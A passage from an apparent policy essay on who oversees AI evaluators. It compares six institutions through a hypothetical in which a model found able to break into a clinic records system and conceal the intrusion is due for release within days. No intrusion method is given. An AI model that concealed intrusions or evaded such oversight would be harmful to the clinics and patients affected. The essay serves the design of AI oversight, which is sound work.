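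*Insurance-led certification* would make insurance cover conditional on an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require AI developers that sell to the state to hold explicit cover for AI risks. This would give insurers some power over any developer that wanted public contracts.

*Protection for outside researchers* would help people who test AI systems without pay or permission. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Brundage and colleagues support legal "safe harbours" for researchers who follow established good practice. American prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or banning them. Protection for outside researchers is the cheapest of the six institutions and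 adds testers whom no developer pays, but it gives nobody the power to stop anything.

### A fault found on Monday

Suppose an evaluator earns 70 per cent of its income from one developer, and no one else is qualified to test the developer's new model. On Monday the evaluator discovers that the model can break into a records system used by thousands of clinics and conceal the intrusion. The developer plans to release the model on Friday, and the evaluator is bound by its contract with the developer to keep its findings confidential.

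If no outside institution is involved, the developer's managers learn of the fault and decide alone what to do. They may well delay the release. If they don't, the evaluator can disclose the fault publicly only by breaking its contract and losing most of its income.

| Institution | Who else learns by Friday | Who else can delay the release | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing board | The board, if evaluators must report serious faults | The board, if the law lets it order a pause | Its members argue until after Friday |
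| Audit overseer | Probably nobody, since it inspects finished audits | Nobody | It can't credibly ban the only qualified evaluator |
| State-run evaluation | The agency, if it tests the model or receives the report | The agency, if releases need its approval | Its staff can't confirm the fault in four days |
| Licensed competing regulators | The government, if the licence requires a report | The evaluator, now the developer's regulator | With no competitor, the threat to revoke its licence is weak |
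| Insurance-led certification | The insurer, if the policy requires disclosure | Nobody, though the insurer can withdraw cover | The developer releases the model uninsured |
| Protection for outside researchers | Nobody, since the model isn't public yet | Nobody | Criminals find the fault before the researchers do |

Almost every entry in the second column depends on a duty to report. Even a small public office could warn the makers of the records system before Friday if that duty existed, while a large and expensive board might learn nothing without it. The Swedish guards are a useful precedent because their duty to the public overrides their employer's instructions when an officer calls on them. An evaluator's duty could be narrower, covering only faults likely to cause serious harm to outsiders.

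A reporting duty has drawbacks. A developer might limit the evaluator's tests in the last week before a release so that they find nothing to report. A detailed report could also help criminals if it leaked, so the evaluator could first send a short description and withhold the method of attack until the recipient had shown it could store the details safely.

Somebody also needs the power to act on the report. Hadfield and Clark's model might give that power to the evaluator, which is risky when the developer provides 70 per cent of the evaluator's income. Hadfield and Clark recognise that their market needs several regulators and that companies must be able to switch between them. They also suggest limiting the share of a market that one regulator can serve. None of this is possible with only one qualified evaluator, so their plan would have to wait until there were more. Random assignment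 and central payment would make the evaluator less dependent on the developer, but they wouldn't produce a second evaluator.

The evaluator may also be wrong. A public agency with less expertise could struggle to tell a real fault from an evaluator's mistake, and an unnecessary delay might cost the developer millions of dollars. One answer is an automatic pause of perhaps ten days, during which the evaluator repeats the test in front of the developer's engineers and a public official. Even an official who couldn't design the test could see whether the model broke into the records system again.

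Nodal theorists would look for allies instead. If the contract allowed it, the evaluator could tell the clinics' software supplier, the developer's insurer and its largest customers, any of whom might persuade the developer to wait. This could be quicker than going to a regulator and needs no new agency, but it does require a law that makes the confidentiality clause unenforceable for serious dangers. Because only the state can pass that law, the nodal and anchored theories are closer on this point than their proponents' disagreements suggest.

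### When the government has a stake

The case is harder if the government wants the release to go ahead. Suppose the government owns a tenth of the developer, plans to use the model in its armed forces and has told voters that the country is winning an AI race. The evaluator reports the fault to a public agency on Monday night, and a minister asks the agency to wait until after Friday to look at it again.

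State-run evaluation fails most easily here, because the government that employs the testers also wants the product. An audit overseer would be only partly safer. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints and can remove the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and it dismissed the board's chairman in 2021, a few months after a change of president. Licensed regulators would also depend on the government for their licences.

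Insurers and outside researchers are more independent, but a government can weaken them too. In 1957 Congress wanted the nuclear power industry to grow, so it limited the companies' liability and promised public money for damage above their private insurance. A similar limit for AI companies would give insurers less reason to object to a risky release.

The history of nuclear power also offers a partial remedy. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Lister and Jones similarly argue that a buyer of policing shouldn't regulate the market. A ministry that holds shares in a developer or buys its models shouldn't supervise the people who test those models.

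Separate agencies may still answer to the same president or cabinet. Northern Ireland's Policing Board spreads control more widely, because its designers expected each community to distrust a body that the other controlled. Parties in the regional assembly share ten of the 19 seats according to their strength, and independents hold the other nine. A similar board for AI would be harder for one government to silence, but it could deadlock, so its rules should let a minority of members order the ten-day pause.

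The evaluator could also be required to report to two bodies at the same time, one of them outside the government's control. That body might be a parliamentary committee with an opposition chair, or another country's AI institute. A foreign institute couldn't stop the release in the developer's home country, and the developer might reasonably worry about revealing its secrets. But the institute could check the finding, warn clinics in its own country and ask its government to keep the model off the market there.
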